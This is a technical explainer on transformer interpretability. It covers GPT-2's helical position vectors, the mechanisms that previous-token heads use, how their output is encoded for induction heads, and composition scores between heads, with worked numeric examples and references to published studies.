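Unlike the two-layer attention-only models, GPT-2 small has twelve layers and MLP blocks. Its 1,024 learned position vectors have 768 entries each, but about 90 percent of their variance lies in three directions, where the vectors trace a helix. The first and last positions, 0 and 1,023, are far from the curve. The same shape appears in eight of nine GPT-2 models, including five that Stanford trained. GPT-2 XL shows only a rough version.

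A helix is a circle with a straight line added:

p_t ≈ (cos ωt, sin ωt, ct)

The circle lets a single matrix shift any position by one step, as in the sinusoidal case. The third coordinate grows steadily with t, so a head can use it to attend more to later positions. Both parts appear in the attention scores of GPT-2's first layer.

### The first layer of GPT-2, term by term

The four-way split of the score into p–p, p–e, e–p and e–e terms leaves out layer normalization and the bias vectors that GPT-2 adds to its queries and keys. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, include both. Layer normalization divides the input at position i by σ_i, the standard deviation of its entries, and then applies a fixed linear map that can be merged into W_Q and W_K. The score becomes

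s_ij = (e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (bᵀ e_j + bᵀ p_j) / σ_j

The vector b comes from the query bias. It adds two terms that depend only on the attended token and its position. The key bias drops out because, for a given query, it adds the same amount to every score.

Kamoda and colleagues could read most of this off the weights, without running the model on any text. They found two different trends in the position terms:

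- The bᵀp_j term rises steadily with j in almost the whole context. The mask hides everything after the current token, so the highest scores it leaves are those of the nearest tokens.
- The p–p term goes up and down like a wave, and it is also high for nearby tokens.

Adding the two terms and applying the softmax concentrated attention on nearby tokens and almost eliminated the distant bumps of the wave. These trends match the two parts of the helix, though this is my interpretation of the two results together.

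The token terms differ a lot between heads. In head 1 of the first layer, the e–e term ranges from −47 to 127 and is highest when the attended token is identical to the current one. In head 7, it ranges from −35 to 31 and tends to be higher for tokens that form a word or name with the current one. When the current token is "iens", the highest-scoring earlier tokens include " sap" and "Al", which make "sapiens" and "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues compared the heads' scores with word-pair frequencies in a web corpus and found that head 7 was the best of the 12 heads at telling frequent pairs from rare ones.

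Kamoda and colleagues then compared the position terms with real attention on web text from position 500. For head 7 the two agreed, with high attention on the nearest tokens. For head 1, the position terms predicted attention mainly to the current token, but the real pattern was different. They attribute the difference to the e–e term, which spans a much wider range than the 40 or so points of head 1's p–p term. You therefore can't tell from the position terms alone where a first-layer head will attend, unless its token terms are small.

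They removed one term at a time and measured how much the attention pattern changed. Removing the e–e term or either of the two position terms changed it a lot, while removing the p–e or e–p term changed it less. The bᵀe_j term also mattered. In head 7 it has a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so it raises the attention scores of rare tokens wherever they appear. Head 7 therefore attends to nearby tokens, but how much depends on which tokens they are. L0H3 in the two-layer model is a cleaner previous-token head, at least on random tokens.

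### What layer normalization does to the peak

The σ terms may explain why adding tokens weakens a peak that comes from position. With position vectors only, the p–p term is divided by the variance of p (σ_i times σ_j). Adding the token embeddings raises this divisor. If p and e are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the divisor doubles and every difference in the p–p term is halved. A lead of 6 for the previous token, which makes its weight about 400 times that of a neighbour, becomes a lead of 3, which makes it only about 20 times as large. Kamoda and colleagues report that p and e are nearly uncorrelated in GPT-2. The same effect could explain part of the 0.07 weight on each neighbour in L0H3, if the two-layer model adds its position vectors before it normalizes, as GPT-2 does.

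Layer normalization also raises the score of position 0 relative to other positions. The position vector there has an exceptionally high variance, so σ_0 is large. The raw score for position 0 is negative, and dividing it by a larger σ brings it closer to zero. For example, a raw score of −40 becomes −20 with σ = 2 but −5 with σ = 8. Position 0 can therefore receive attention when no other position scores well. As the context gets longer, the rising term for nearby tokens can exceed this advantage, and in some heads the attention to position 0 disappears.

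By contrast, position 1,023 has unusually low variance, and the p–p scores from it are flat and close to zero. Kamoda and colleagues suspect undertraining, since GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens and never had to predict what follows the last one. A first-layer head that relies on the p–p term to find the previous token would get no help from it at that position.

### Positional kernels

A positional kernel condenses the position part of a head into a single attention pattern. If P_j and E_j are the positional and content parts of the score for position j, the exponential in the softmax turns their sum into a product:

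weight_j ∝ exp(P_j) × exp(E_j)

The positional kernel is the softmax of the P_j alone. In the first layer, it is the attention pattern the head would have if every position held the same token. Content then multiplies each entry of the kernel, and the softmax normalizes the resulting weights to sum to 1.

In a local head, the content factor can easily change which token gets the most attention. Suppose the kernel gives 0.6 to the previous token and 0.2 to the one before it. If the token two back matches the current token so well that its content factor is five times the previous token's, the weights are in the ratio 0.6 to 1.0, and the head attends mainly to the token two back.

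In GPT-2 small, the kernels fall into a few shapes that hardly change with the query. In the first layer, heads 3, 4 and 7 have sharp local kernels, heads 5 and 11 are close to uniform, and the other seven decay slowly. The effective token count, 1/Σ_j kernel_j², measures the spread, and is 1 for a perfect previous-token kernel and m for a kernel that is uniform over m tokens. By this measure, local kernels are especially common in layers 2 to 4, which contain GPT-2 small's strongest previous-token heads.

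### Recent, but not the current token

In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads attend more on average to the previous token than to the token at any other offset, so they count as previous-token heads by a loose definition. Their selectivity varies widely. L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, and L4H11 gives it about a hundred times as much.

These heads don't need exact position vectors. Averaging GPT-2's position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens share one vector, leaves the attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 almost unchanged. The model's output also barely changes, and performance starts to break down only with groups of 50 or 100. A head that found the previous token by rotating the original position vectors one step would fail under this averaging, because tokens in the same group have identical position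 vectors.

The missing information comes from earlier layers. A head that spreads its attention over all earlier tokens writes an average of their position vectors, and this average changes slightly with every new token, even inside a group. At position 13 it mixes ten copies of the first group's vector with four of the second's, and at position 14 it mixes ten with five. Later heads can read this signal. You can see it by giving GPT-2 one token repeated 1,024 times and looking at how the residual stream varies with position. After the first layer, the residual stream still traces a helix in nearly the same three directions, but the helix differs from the original one.

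L2H2 uses this signal in a way that looks odd at first. Before the mask, its scores keep rising past the current token, so the highest scores belong to the future. Only the current token breaks the trend, with a score well below its neighbours. The head reaches the previous token in three steps:

1. The position signal gives later tokens higher scores than earlier ones.
2. The head lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, which always includes the current token itself.
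3. The mask removes the future tokens.

The previous token has the highest remaining score. In a made-up example with six visible tokens, each step back lowers a token's score by 1.1, and a match with the current token lowers it by 4.

| Offset | Score from recency | Weight after the mask | Score with the match penalty | Weight after the mask | Weight if the previous token equals the current one |
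|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.2 | masked | 2.2 | masked | masked |
| −1 | 1.1 | masked | 1.1 | masked | masked |
| 0 | 0 | 0.668 | −4.0 | 0.036 | 0.097 |
| 1 | −1.1 | 0.222 | −1.1 | 0.646 | 0.032 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 0.074 | −2.2 | 0.215 | 0.588 |
| 3 | −3.3 | 0.025 | −3.3 | 0.072 | 0.196 |
| 4 | −4.4 | 0.008 | −4.4 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| 5 | −5.5 | 0.003 | −5.5 | 0.008 | 0.022 |

With recency alone, the head attends to the current token. The penalty moves most of that attention to the previous token, giving it a weight of about 0.65, close to L3H3's. If each step back lowers the score by a, the previous token's weight can't exceed about 1 − e^(−a), even if the penalty removes all attention to the current token. This limit is about two thirds when a is 1.1, and reaching 0.99 requires a to be about 4.6.

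The last column shows the weakness of this mechanism. When the text repeats a token, the penalty also applies to the previous token, and attention shifts to offset 2. GPT-2's heads have trouble with repeated tokens too, and even L4H11 has difficulty attending to the previous token when it is identical to the current one.

### Why a slope can beat a peak

The rotation puts its peak at the previous position, where a cosine is flat. A slope uses the part of the wave where it is steepest. To get one, the head turns the position vector of the query by a quarter turn, so that it points along the tangent of the circle:

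(−sin ωt, cos ωt) · (cos ωs, sin ωs) = sin(ω(s − t)) = −sin(ωd)

For ω = 0.1 and a scale of β, offset 1 now leads offset 2 by 0.099β, compared with only 0.005β under the rotation. A lead of 4.6 therefore requires a β of about 47 instead of 920. The difference matters because token content leaks into the same directions as the position signal, and a small lead is easily lost in that noise.

The slope gives the current token an even higher score than the previous one, which is why the head needs the penalty. The slope also works only locally, because −sin(ωd) becomes positive once the key is more than half a turn back, or about 31 tokens at ω = 0.1. The score peaks at 47 tokens back, far above its value at offset 1. A helix that turns slowly enough avoids this, and so does a steady extra slope like the one Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer. With β = 47, the extra slope has to be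 a little over 1.1 per token to do so.

### The sharper head in layer 4

L4H11 works differently from L2H2 and similar heads. Before the mask, their scores have a dark line along the main diagonal, at offset 0. L4H11's scores have a bright line at offset 1, so it directly raises the previous token's score.

L4H11 can single out the previous token because earlier heads, such as L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7, have already copied information from position t−1 into position t. L4H11 can probably form its query from that copy and match it with the original at t−1. Two interventions support this. The first averages the position signal in groups of ten just before a given layer. It badly disrupts L2H2 but barely affects L4H11, which must therefore get most of its information elsewhere. The second prevents every fifth position from attending to the one before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupts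 L4H11's attention pattern even though the position vectors are intact. Later layers use L4H11's output, since redirecting its attention and doubling its output changes which token GPT-2 copies.

### Can the second mechanism work in a first layer?

In principle, a first-layer head can single out the previous token, because the slope and match penalty it needs are both available before any other head has run. GPT-2's first layer has the slope in the bᵀp_j term. The penalty needs an e–e term that is strongly negative for identical tokens, the opposite of head 1's. W_QK can represent this, but with only 64 dimensions for around 50,000 tokens, it would also penalize tokens that merely resemble the current one.

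A first-layer head has no position signal refined by other heads, so it depends on the original position vectors. This fits a preliminary run of the same averaging test in layer 0, which made little difference to most heads but affected L0H4 and L0H7, both of which have local kernels. Neither a slope nor a rotation can distinguish ten neighbouring tokens that share a vector, so the result doesn't show which of the two mechanisms these heads use.

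For L0H3 in the two-layer model, the evidence is clearly against both a slope and a match penalty. A slope would have given the current token the highest score in the run with position vectors only, but offsets 0 and 2 scored nearly the same. A match penalty would have caused a dip at the current token in the run with token embeddings only, and there was none.

One can test which mechanism any first-layer head uses by feeding the model one token repeated many times. Every position then gets the same match penalty, which cancels in the softmax. A head that relies on the penalty reverts to attending to the current token, as in the third column of the table, while a head that rotates position vectors still attends to the previous one.

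## What does the head write about the previous token?

Once you know the attention weights of a first-layer head, the OV circuit determines everything it writes. Let u_t stand for W_OV e_t, the vector that the head writes when it gives all its attention to token t. In a model that keeps position vectors out of the residual stream, the output at position i is

h_i = Σ_j A_ij u_t(j)

where t(j) is the token at position j. With perfect previous-token attention, only one term is left and the head writes u_t(i−1). This vector is the head's code for the preceding token. The code doesn't depend on where the token stands, because the attention weights only mix positions and W_OV acts on each token separately. Layer normalization changes the length of the code a little but not its direction.

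### A mixture in numbers

Real heads write a weighted mixture of codes. Suppose the text contains [Z][A][B], and at [B] the head gives 0.60 of its attention to [A], 0.26 to BOS and 0.07 each to [B] and [Z]. The two weights of 0.07 are the ones L0H3 has in the public two-layer model, and the other two are made up. The head then writes

h = 0.60 u_A + 0.26 u_BOS + 0.07 u_B + 0.07 u_Z

If the four codes are equally long and at right angles to each other, [A] accounts for 82 percent of the squared length of this vector, and BOS accounts for most of the rest.

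The BOS part is less of a problem than one would expect from its attention weight. Elhage and colleagues note that the tokens where heads rest their attention have small value vectors, so they plot attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector. If u_BOS is a tenth as long as the other codes, the share of [A] rises to 97 percent. The BOS part is also nearly the same at every position, and a constant added to every key drops out of the next layer's softmax.

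Attention to the neighbouring positions does more damage, because it puts the code for [A] in the wrong places. The code appears with weight 0.60 at [B], where it belongs, but also with weight 0.07 at [A] itself and at the token after [B]. If an induction head gives a score of β for a full-strength match, [B] now scores 0.53β higher than these two positions instead of β higher. At β = 10, [B] gets about 200 times (e^5.3) as much attention as each of them, compared with 22,000 times for a perfect previous-token head. The second layer can compensate by raising β to about 19.

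Raising β helps only if the record is about equally strong at every position, but in trained heads its strength varies. For example, L0H0's record is weaker at " Barcelona" because much of the head's attention there goes to the start token.

### Why a plain copy loses the order

In the simplest case, W_OV would be the identity matrix and the head would write the previous token's embedding unchanged. The residual stream at the last position would then hold e_B + e_A after the text [A][B] and the same vector after [B][A], so later layers could not recover the order of the two tokens from that position.

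An induction head would fail for the same reason. Suppose the embeddings in the earlier sequence, BOS [A][B][C][D][A], are orthogonal unit vectors. The query at position 5 contains e_A and, because of the copy, e_D. The table gives the scores for two cases. In the first, the previous token's embedding is copied unchanged and the second layer looks for equal vectors. In the second, the previous token has a code in its own directions, and the second layer compares the current token's embedding with that code.

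| Position | Token | Previous token | Score with a plain copy | Score with a separate code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [A] | BOS | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | [B] | [A] | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | [C] | [B] | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | [D] | [C] | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | [A] | [D] | 2 | 0 |

With the plain copy, the head attends mostly to the current position, and position 2 ties with two wrong positions. With the separate code, position 2 is the only match.

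Rescaling the copy does not solve the problem. If the head writes 3e_A instead of e_A, the two orders leave different sums, 3e_A + e_B and 3e_B + e_A. But W_K and W_V are linear, so apart from the factor of 3, they treat e_A the same way whether it came from the current token or the previous one. The induction head therefore could not read the previous token in its keys and ignore it in its values. At position 2, its OV circuit should copy [B], but it would raise the logit of [A] three times as much as that of [B].

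### A new code for the old token

The head therefore has to move the token into directions where the current token's embedding has little or no content. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write this step as a map from the embedding w_E(a) to a new vector w_1(a) = W_O W_V w_E(a), which is u_a in the notation above. The induction head then needs a matrix that pairs each token with its new code:

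W_QK(induction) = Σ_k e_k u_kᵀ

The term for token k adds about 1 to the score when the query contains that token's embedding and the key contains its code, and about 0 otherwise. At position 2 the key input is e_B + u_A, which contains A's code, so the query e_A scores about 1. At position 1 the key input is e_A + u_BOS, which contains A's embedding but not its code, so the same query scores about 0. The last column of the table lists these scores.

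Almost any matrix works for the re-encoding. If the entries of a matrix W are random Gaussians with variance 1/d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream, then Wx is about as long as x and nearly orthogonal to it. The cosine similarity between them is typically around 1/√d in magnitude, or about 0.09 for d = 128.

Bietti and colleagues checked this by training a two-layer model with one head per layer on a synthetic task. The vocabulary was the 65 characters of a small Shakespeare file, and each sequence was 256 characters long. In each sequence, each of a few randomly chosen trigger characters was always followed by the same character, and the model had to predict that character from the trigger's second occurrence on. They froze the embeddings and the first layer's W_V and W_O at their random starting values, so training could not change the code, but it could change the attention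 matrices of both layers and the second layer's output matrix. The model still reached near-perfect accuracy.

This is good evidence that the code doesn't have to be learned, at least when there are enough dimensions for every character to have its own direction, as there were here with 65 characters and 128 dimensions. The head was also as wide as the residual stream, whereas heads in ordinary models are much narrower. An appendix to the paper extends the construction to narrow heads, but only if the head's dimension is large enough to keep the codes nearly at right angles to each other.

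When Bietti and colleagues trained all the parameters, including the embeddings, and added layer normalization and a nonlinear MLP block, what each matrix had stored was similar to what they measured in the simpler model. So the model still re-encodes the token and learns a matching second layer when its embeddings are trained.

### Fitting 50,000 tokens into 64 dimensions

A typical head has dimension 64. W_V reduces the 768 entries of the residual stream to 64 numbers, and W_O expands those back into a vector of 768 entries. Everything the head writes therefore lies in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, where at most 64 codes can be orthogonal to each other. The vocabulary has around 50,000 tokens, so their codes have to overlap.

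Random codes show how much. The overlap of two random vectors of length 1 in 64 dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of

1/√64 = 0.125

For a given token, though, there are 50,000 chances of an unusually large overlap. A standard estimate of the largest is

√(2 ln V / 64) = √(2 × 10.8 / 64) ≈ 0.58

where V is the size of the vocabulary. The estimate treats overlaps as Gaussian, which exaggerates the extremes in so few dimensions. The exact distribution for random directions gives about 0.50.

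A token's overlap with its own code is 1, so the true token always scores highest if the record contains no noise. Suppose the record consists of the code for [A] plus an unrelated vector n times as long, from other heads or from the current token's embedding. The sum has length √(1 + n²), and the best-fitting wrong token scores about half of that. The right token scores about 1, so it still scores highest until n reaches about 1.7, or 1.4 with the cruder estimate. The head can therefore tolerate noise somewhat longer than the signal, counting only noise inside its own 64 directions. Experiments are needed to measure how accurately the token can be recovered in practice.

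An induction head only has to distinguish the tokens in its context, which is easier than picking one token out of 50,000. Suppose there is one match and 1,000 other positions, with β = 10. If all codes were at right angles, the match would get 22,026/(22,026 + 1,000), or about 96 percent of the attention. With random codes, overlaps raise the scores of some wrong positions and lower others. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the raised ones count for more, and the average weight of a wrong position goes up by a factor of about 2.2 (e^(100/128)). The match still gets about 91 percent of the attention, or about 98 percent at β = 12. Crowding the codes into 64 dimensions therefore takes only a little attention away from the match, and a slightly higher β makes up for it.

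Trained embeddings are not random, so the codes computed from them are not random either. W_OV is linear, so tokens with similar embeddings get similar codes, and two tokens whose embeddings differ only in the 704 directions that W_V discards get exactly the same code. The codes for variants such as " Ralph" and "Ralph", or for a word and its capitalized form, probably overlap far more than 0.125, and those for unrelated tokens perhaps less.

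Trained codes may also fill the 64 dimensions unevenly. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a large residual stream, the token embeddings occupy a relatively small fraction of its dimensions. If the codes in a head were spread over only 32 of its 64 dimensions, the typical overlap would rise to 0.18 and the largest to about 0.66.

Similar codes for similar tokens have a use as well as a drawback. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads as repeating sequences both exactly and approximately, and giving related tokens similar codes is one way to get approximate matches. Bietti and colleagues did not measure how far trained codes depart from random ones, so the figures for random codes are best read as a baseline.

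### When the record also contains a position

In a model like GPT-2, the head also writes W_OV p_(i−1), a trace of the preceding position, unless W_V filters it out.

The extra term adds information only if the head is imperfect, because the mixture of position vectors then depends on where the head attended. A perfect head always attends one position back, and the residual stream already holds the current position, which determines the previous one.

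Filtering out the position information is easy in GPT-2 small, because W_V discards 704 of 768 directions and the position vectors mostly vary along three. The frozen model of Bietti and colleagues could not filter it out this way, since its position vectors passed through the same random W_V and W_O as the tokens. It still solved the task, because the position part was nearly at right angles to every token's code and so had little effect when multiplied by the second layer's matrix.

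### A direct effect on the next token

Whatever a head adds to the residual stream also reaches the unembedding, so a previous-token head changes the model's predictions even if no second-layer head reads its output. Leaving out the other heads, the logit of a token c at position i is

logit(c) = (W_U e_t(i))_c + (W_U W_OV e_t(i−1))_c

The first term depends on the current token and the second on the previous one. Together they roughly model three-token sequences, with each of the two known tokens contributing separately to the prediction of the third.

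Because the votes simply add up, such a model cannot represent combinations. Elhage and colleagues describe the resulting errors in one-layer models. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Here is the same problem for a previous-token head, with made-up numbers in which "keep" adds 2 to the logits of both " mind" and " bay":

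| Text so far | Logit of " mind" | Logit of " bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 |
| at | 0 | 1 |
| keep in | 3 | 2 |
| keep at | 2 | 3 |

"Keep" makes both endings more likely relative to the rest of the vocabulary. But " mind" leads " bay" by 1 after "in", with or without "keep", so the head does not affect the choice between them.

Elhage and colleagues measured how much such direct effects matter in their two-layer model by freezing the attention patterns and removing some of the paths from the heads to the logits. The frozen patterns already include the first layer's effect on the second layer's keys, so the comparison isolates the heads' direct contributions. The second-layer heads contributed more than the first-layer heads. This result covers all the first-layer heads together, not the previous-token head alone, but it suggests that the previous-token head's importance doesn't lie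 mainly in its direct effect on the logits.

A later head can also move the record to another position. If the next layer has a second previous-token head, it attends to position i−1, where the code for the token at i−2 is stored, and copies that code to position i. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often see heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads in a row had only a small effect on the loss.

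### Why the copying test gives the wrong answer

The eigenvalue test by which Elhage and colleagues identified copying heads applies to this direct path. It uses the matrix

M = W_U W_OV W_E

which has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An eigenvector of M is a combination of tokens that M turns into a multiple of itself, and the multiple is the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to those tokens raises their own logits. A head with mostly positive eigenvalues is therefore a copying head, on average.

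For a previous-token head, copying in this sense would mean predicting [A] after [A][B]. The induction circuit does not need this prediction because it uses the code of [A] in the second layer's keys, and that path does not go through W_U.

The test can rank previous-token heads in the wrong order. Suppose W_U is the transpose of W_E, as it is in some models. A head with W_OV equal to the identity then gets M = W_EᵀW_E, which has no negative eigenvalues, so the head passes perfectly even though it cannot distinguish "A then B" from "B then A". A head with a random code gets many complex eigenvalues, with about as many positive as negative real parts, so it fails, although Bietti and colleagues showed that such a code works.

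The eigenvalues of W_OV make the contrast sharper. The nonzero eigenvalues of W_OV = W_O W_V are the same as those of the much smaller matrix W_V W_O, which describes how much of its own output the head would read back in. An ideal re-encoding writes only into directions that W_V doesn't read, so W_V W_O and every eigenvalue of W_OV are zero. A strong copying signal in these eigenvalues would suggest that the head is writing the previous token on top of the current one.

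For the induction circuit, the matrix W_Eᵀ W_QK(induction) W_OV(previous-token) W_E scores every pair of a current token and a recorded one. Elhage and colleagues also applied the eigenvalue test to this matrix, where positive eigenvalues do indicate that tokens match their own recorded versions.

Even on the right matrix, the test is only a summary. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have positive eigenvalues throughout and still lower the logits of some tokens when the head attends to them. A small example is

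[−1, 3; −2, 4]

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, but the −1 in the top left corner means that the first token lowers its own logit.

### From two records to a pair

After the first layer, the residual stream at each position holds the current token and a code for the previous one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how small transformers use the two together. They trained two-layer models on sequences from Markov chains with 10 states. Each layer had an attention block and an MLP block, and the models used rotary embeddings and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

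The models based their predictions either on how often each state occurred or on which state followed which, depending on how many different chains the training data contained and how long training had lasted. Whenever they used which state followed which, the first attention layer attended mainly to the previous state.

Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the vector passed between two parts of the model with its average over a batch of 512 sequences, one connection at a time, and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the models that had learned to handle chains they had never seen, the first attention layer produced a representation of the current and previous states. Both states then went into the first MLP block, and the second attention layer took its queries, keys and values mainly from that block's output. The researchers note that the first layer's representation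 alone could be enough for an induction head, and suggest that the MLP may remove noise from the pair or map it into a new embedding.

The MLP's role was clearer in models that had instead memorized the training chains. In these models, the second attention layer averaged information across the whole sequence to identify which known chain it came from. Averaging separate records of the current and previous states loses the information about which states occurred together. For example, in both ABABABAB… and AABBAABB…, half of the current states are A and half of the previous states are A, so the average of e_current + u_previous is the same, ½(e_A + e_B + u_A + u_B). But A is always followed by B in the first sequence and only half the time in the second. To distinguish them, the model needs to encode each pair as a whole, which a nonlinear block such as the MLP can do.

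An attention head can't by itself give each pair of tokens its own code. As Bietti and colleagues point out, a linear map sends the sum of two embeddings to the sum of their images, so it can't give the combination a new code. An attention-only transformer therefore keeps the pair as two separate records. For 10 states, these records take at most 20 directions, while giving each pair its own direction would take 100. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs. Induction doesn't need a code for each pair, because the induction head's keys use one record and its values use the other.

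Gibson and colleagues also built a reduced attention-only model whose first layer copies the previous state into a separate "buffer" subspace. The second layer could match states in four ways, each with its own adjustable strength, because the query and the key each hold a current and a previous state. Training raised only the strength of the match between the query's current state and the key's previous state, and the other three stayed at zero. If the first layer had made a plain copy, all four matches would have shared one strength, and the model would have been limited to the plain-copy scores in the table above.

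However, the reduced model assumes the separate subspace, and 10 states fit easily into 64 dimensions. These experiments show what a second layer can do with cleanly separated records, but not how well a head keeps the records apart when it has to encode a full vocabulary.

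## Which directions does the head write to, and does the second layer read the same ones?

An induction head can use the record of the previous token only if its keys read the directions in which the first layer stored it. Gibson and colleagues built their reduced model with a separate buffer subspace for this record. A trained model's subspaces aren't labeled, but its weights are enough to work out which directions a head writes to and which a later head reads.

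### The write subspace

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple pieces. For the OV circuit of a head, it gives

W_OV = Σ_k g_k w_k r_kᵀ

Each piece takes the part of the input along a direction r_k, multiplies it by a gain g_k (the singular value), and writes the result along a direction w_k. The r_k are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the w_k.

A head of dimension 64 has at most 64 pieces with a gain above zero. Their w_k span the head's write subspace, which contains everything the head can add to the residual stream. The columns of W_O span the same subspace if W_V has rank 64. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, estimated the rank of every attention weight matrix in GPT-2 small and found this a reasonable assumption.

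The QK circuit of a second-layer head splits in the same way:

W_QK = Σ_l f_l a_l b_lᵀ

The a_l are directions in the residual stream at the query's position, and the b_l are directions at the key's position. The b_l span the head's key subspace, so anything the first layer writes outside this subspace has no effect on the head's keys.

In a residual stream with 768 entries, twelve heads of dimension 64 could write to twelve subspaces that share no direction, although this would leave no dimensions free for the token embeddings. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel, in which layers can exchange different information through different subspaces.

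### The K-composition score

To measure how strongly a later head's keys depend on an earlier head's output, Elhage and colleagues use the ratio

score = ‖W_QK W_OV‖_F / (‖W_QK‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F)

W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Inserting the two decompositions gives

W_QK W_OV = Σ_l Σ_k f_l g_k (b_l · w_k) a_l r_kᵀ

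The product depends on the overlap between the two heads only through b_l · w_k, the cosine of the angle between a key direction and a write direction. If p_l is the share of f_l² in the sum of all the squared f's, and q_k the same share for the g's, then

score² = Σ_l Σ_k p_l q_k (b_l · w_k)²

The weights p_l q_k add up to 1, so the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines and lies between 0 and 1. It reaches 1 only if each matrix has a single piece and the two pieces line up. Two heads with 64 equal gains and identical subspaces have a score of only 1/√64 = 0.125.

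Unrelated heads also score above zero, because the squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 1/d, whatever the gains are. Chance level is therefore about 1/√d, or 0.036 for d = 768. To correct for this, Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

In this small example, the residual stream has four entries. The first holds the embedding of [A] and the second that of [B]. A previous-token head writes its code for [A] into the third entry and its code for [B] into the fourth. The table compares five possible second-layer heads, each with dimension 2 and equal gains.

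| Second-layer head | Query reads | Key that matches it | Shared dimensions | K-composition score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | [A]; [B] | record of [A]; record of [B] | 2 | 0.71 |
| Crossed | [A]; [B] | record of [B]; record of [A] | 2 | 0.71 |
| Record to record | record of [A]; record of [B] | record of [A]; record of [B] | 2 | 0.71 |
| Half aligned | [A]; [B] | record of [A]; [B] itself | 1 | 0.50 |
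| Embeddings only | [A]; [B] | [A] itself; [B] itself | 0 | 0 |

Chance level here is 1/√4 = 0.5, so the half-aligned head is no more aligned with the first layer than a random head would be.

The crossed head scores as high as the induction head, although it looks for the token after [B] when the current token is [A]. The score measures whether the second layer reads what the first layer wrote, so it can be high for any pairing of tokens. Elhage and colleagues checked the pairing separately by testing the eigenvalues, which were overwhelmingly positive.

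### The published diagram and its correction

Elhage and colleagues computed this score for every pair of heads in their two-layer model, along with the scores for queries and values. Most pairs scored much lower than random matrices. Random subspaces overlap by chance, so a lower score suggests that training reduced the overlap between the heads' subspaces.

In the published diagram, the imperfect previous-token head was the only first-layer head with significant composition of any kind, and it had high K-composition scores with the induction heads. But the diagram was wrong because of a mistake in a library the team had written to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices.

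The library reordered matrix products to make them cheaper to compute. That is safe for some quantities. AB and BA have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the same nonzero eigenvalues. They don't generally have the same Frobenius norm. For example, take

A = [0, 1; 0, 0] and B = [1, 0; 0, 0]

AB is zero and has norm 0, while BA equals A and has norm 1.

The intended numerator was ‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖_F, with W_Q and W_K from the second-layer head and W_O and W_V from the first-layer head. The library computed one of these instead:

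‖W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ‖_F or ‖W_V W_Qᵀ W_K W_O‖_F

Both contain the product W_V W_Qᵀ, which compares the directions the first head reads with the directions the second head's query reads. This product is large in an induction circuit, because both heads read the token embeddings, but it can be small for other kinds of composition. In the table above, the faulty formula gives the record-to-record head a score of 0 instead of the true 0.71, because its queries read entries 3 and 4 while the previous-token head reads entries 1 and 2. The bug therefore left induction circuits visible but hid other connections.

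Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, published the correction with a new diagram. It keeps the link from the previous-token head, and its main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The original claim that a single first-layer head did all the composing was therefore too strong, even for this one small model. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that other two-layer models develop heads that attend to several recent tokens, presumably so that induction heads can match more than one preceding token.

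### Alignment and copying appear together

The diagram describes a model after training. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) tracked the alignment during training in a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer. The vocabulary had 64 tokens and the residual stream had 64 dimensions. Each 64-token training sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice, surrounded by random filler. Some tokens were much more common than others.

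The researchers tested the model on similar sequences and on a harder set, in which all tokens were equally common and the repeated segment had 25 tokens. A model that had learned to copy would do well on both, while one that had only learned which tokens are common would do badly on the harder set.

They tracked two measures of alignment. One, the diagonal score, comes from the matrix M = W_QK W_OV, with W_QK from the second layer and W_OV from the first:

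z = (mean of the diagonal entries − mean of all entries) / (standard deviation of all entries)

If M is roughly a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise, it matches each token with the record of that same token, as an induction head requires. The first head can still encode the token differently, as long as the second head's W_QK undoes the encoding.

In a large matrix whose entries average close to zero, z is approximately the trace divided by the Frobenius norm. This ratio cannot exceed the square root of the matrix's rank, so the highest possible score in this model is about 8. A matrix of independent random numbers would typically score within 0.13 of zero. The diagonal score can separate heads that the K-composition score cannot. In the four-entry example, it is 1.13 for the induction head and −0.38 for the crossed head.

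The other measure, the subspace score, compares the space spanned by the first layer's ten highest-gain write directions with the space spanned by the second layer's ten highest-gain key directions. The score is the highest cosine between any vector in one space and any vector in the other. Song and colleagues could not usefully compare the complete subspaces, because a single head in this model is as wide as the residual stream and can write to all of it.

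This score is high even by chance. The best match between two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space has a cosine of about 0.7, by a standard estimate for large random matrices. A single shared direction brings the score to 1, even if the other nine don't match. Song and colleagues therefore also tried a root-mean-square average over all ten pairs of directions, for which chance level is about 0.4, and subspaces of 5, 15 and 20 dimensions. The results were similar.

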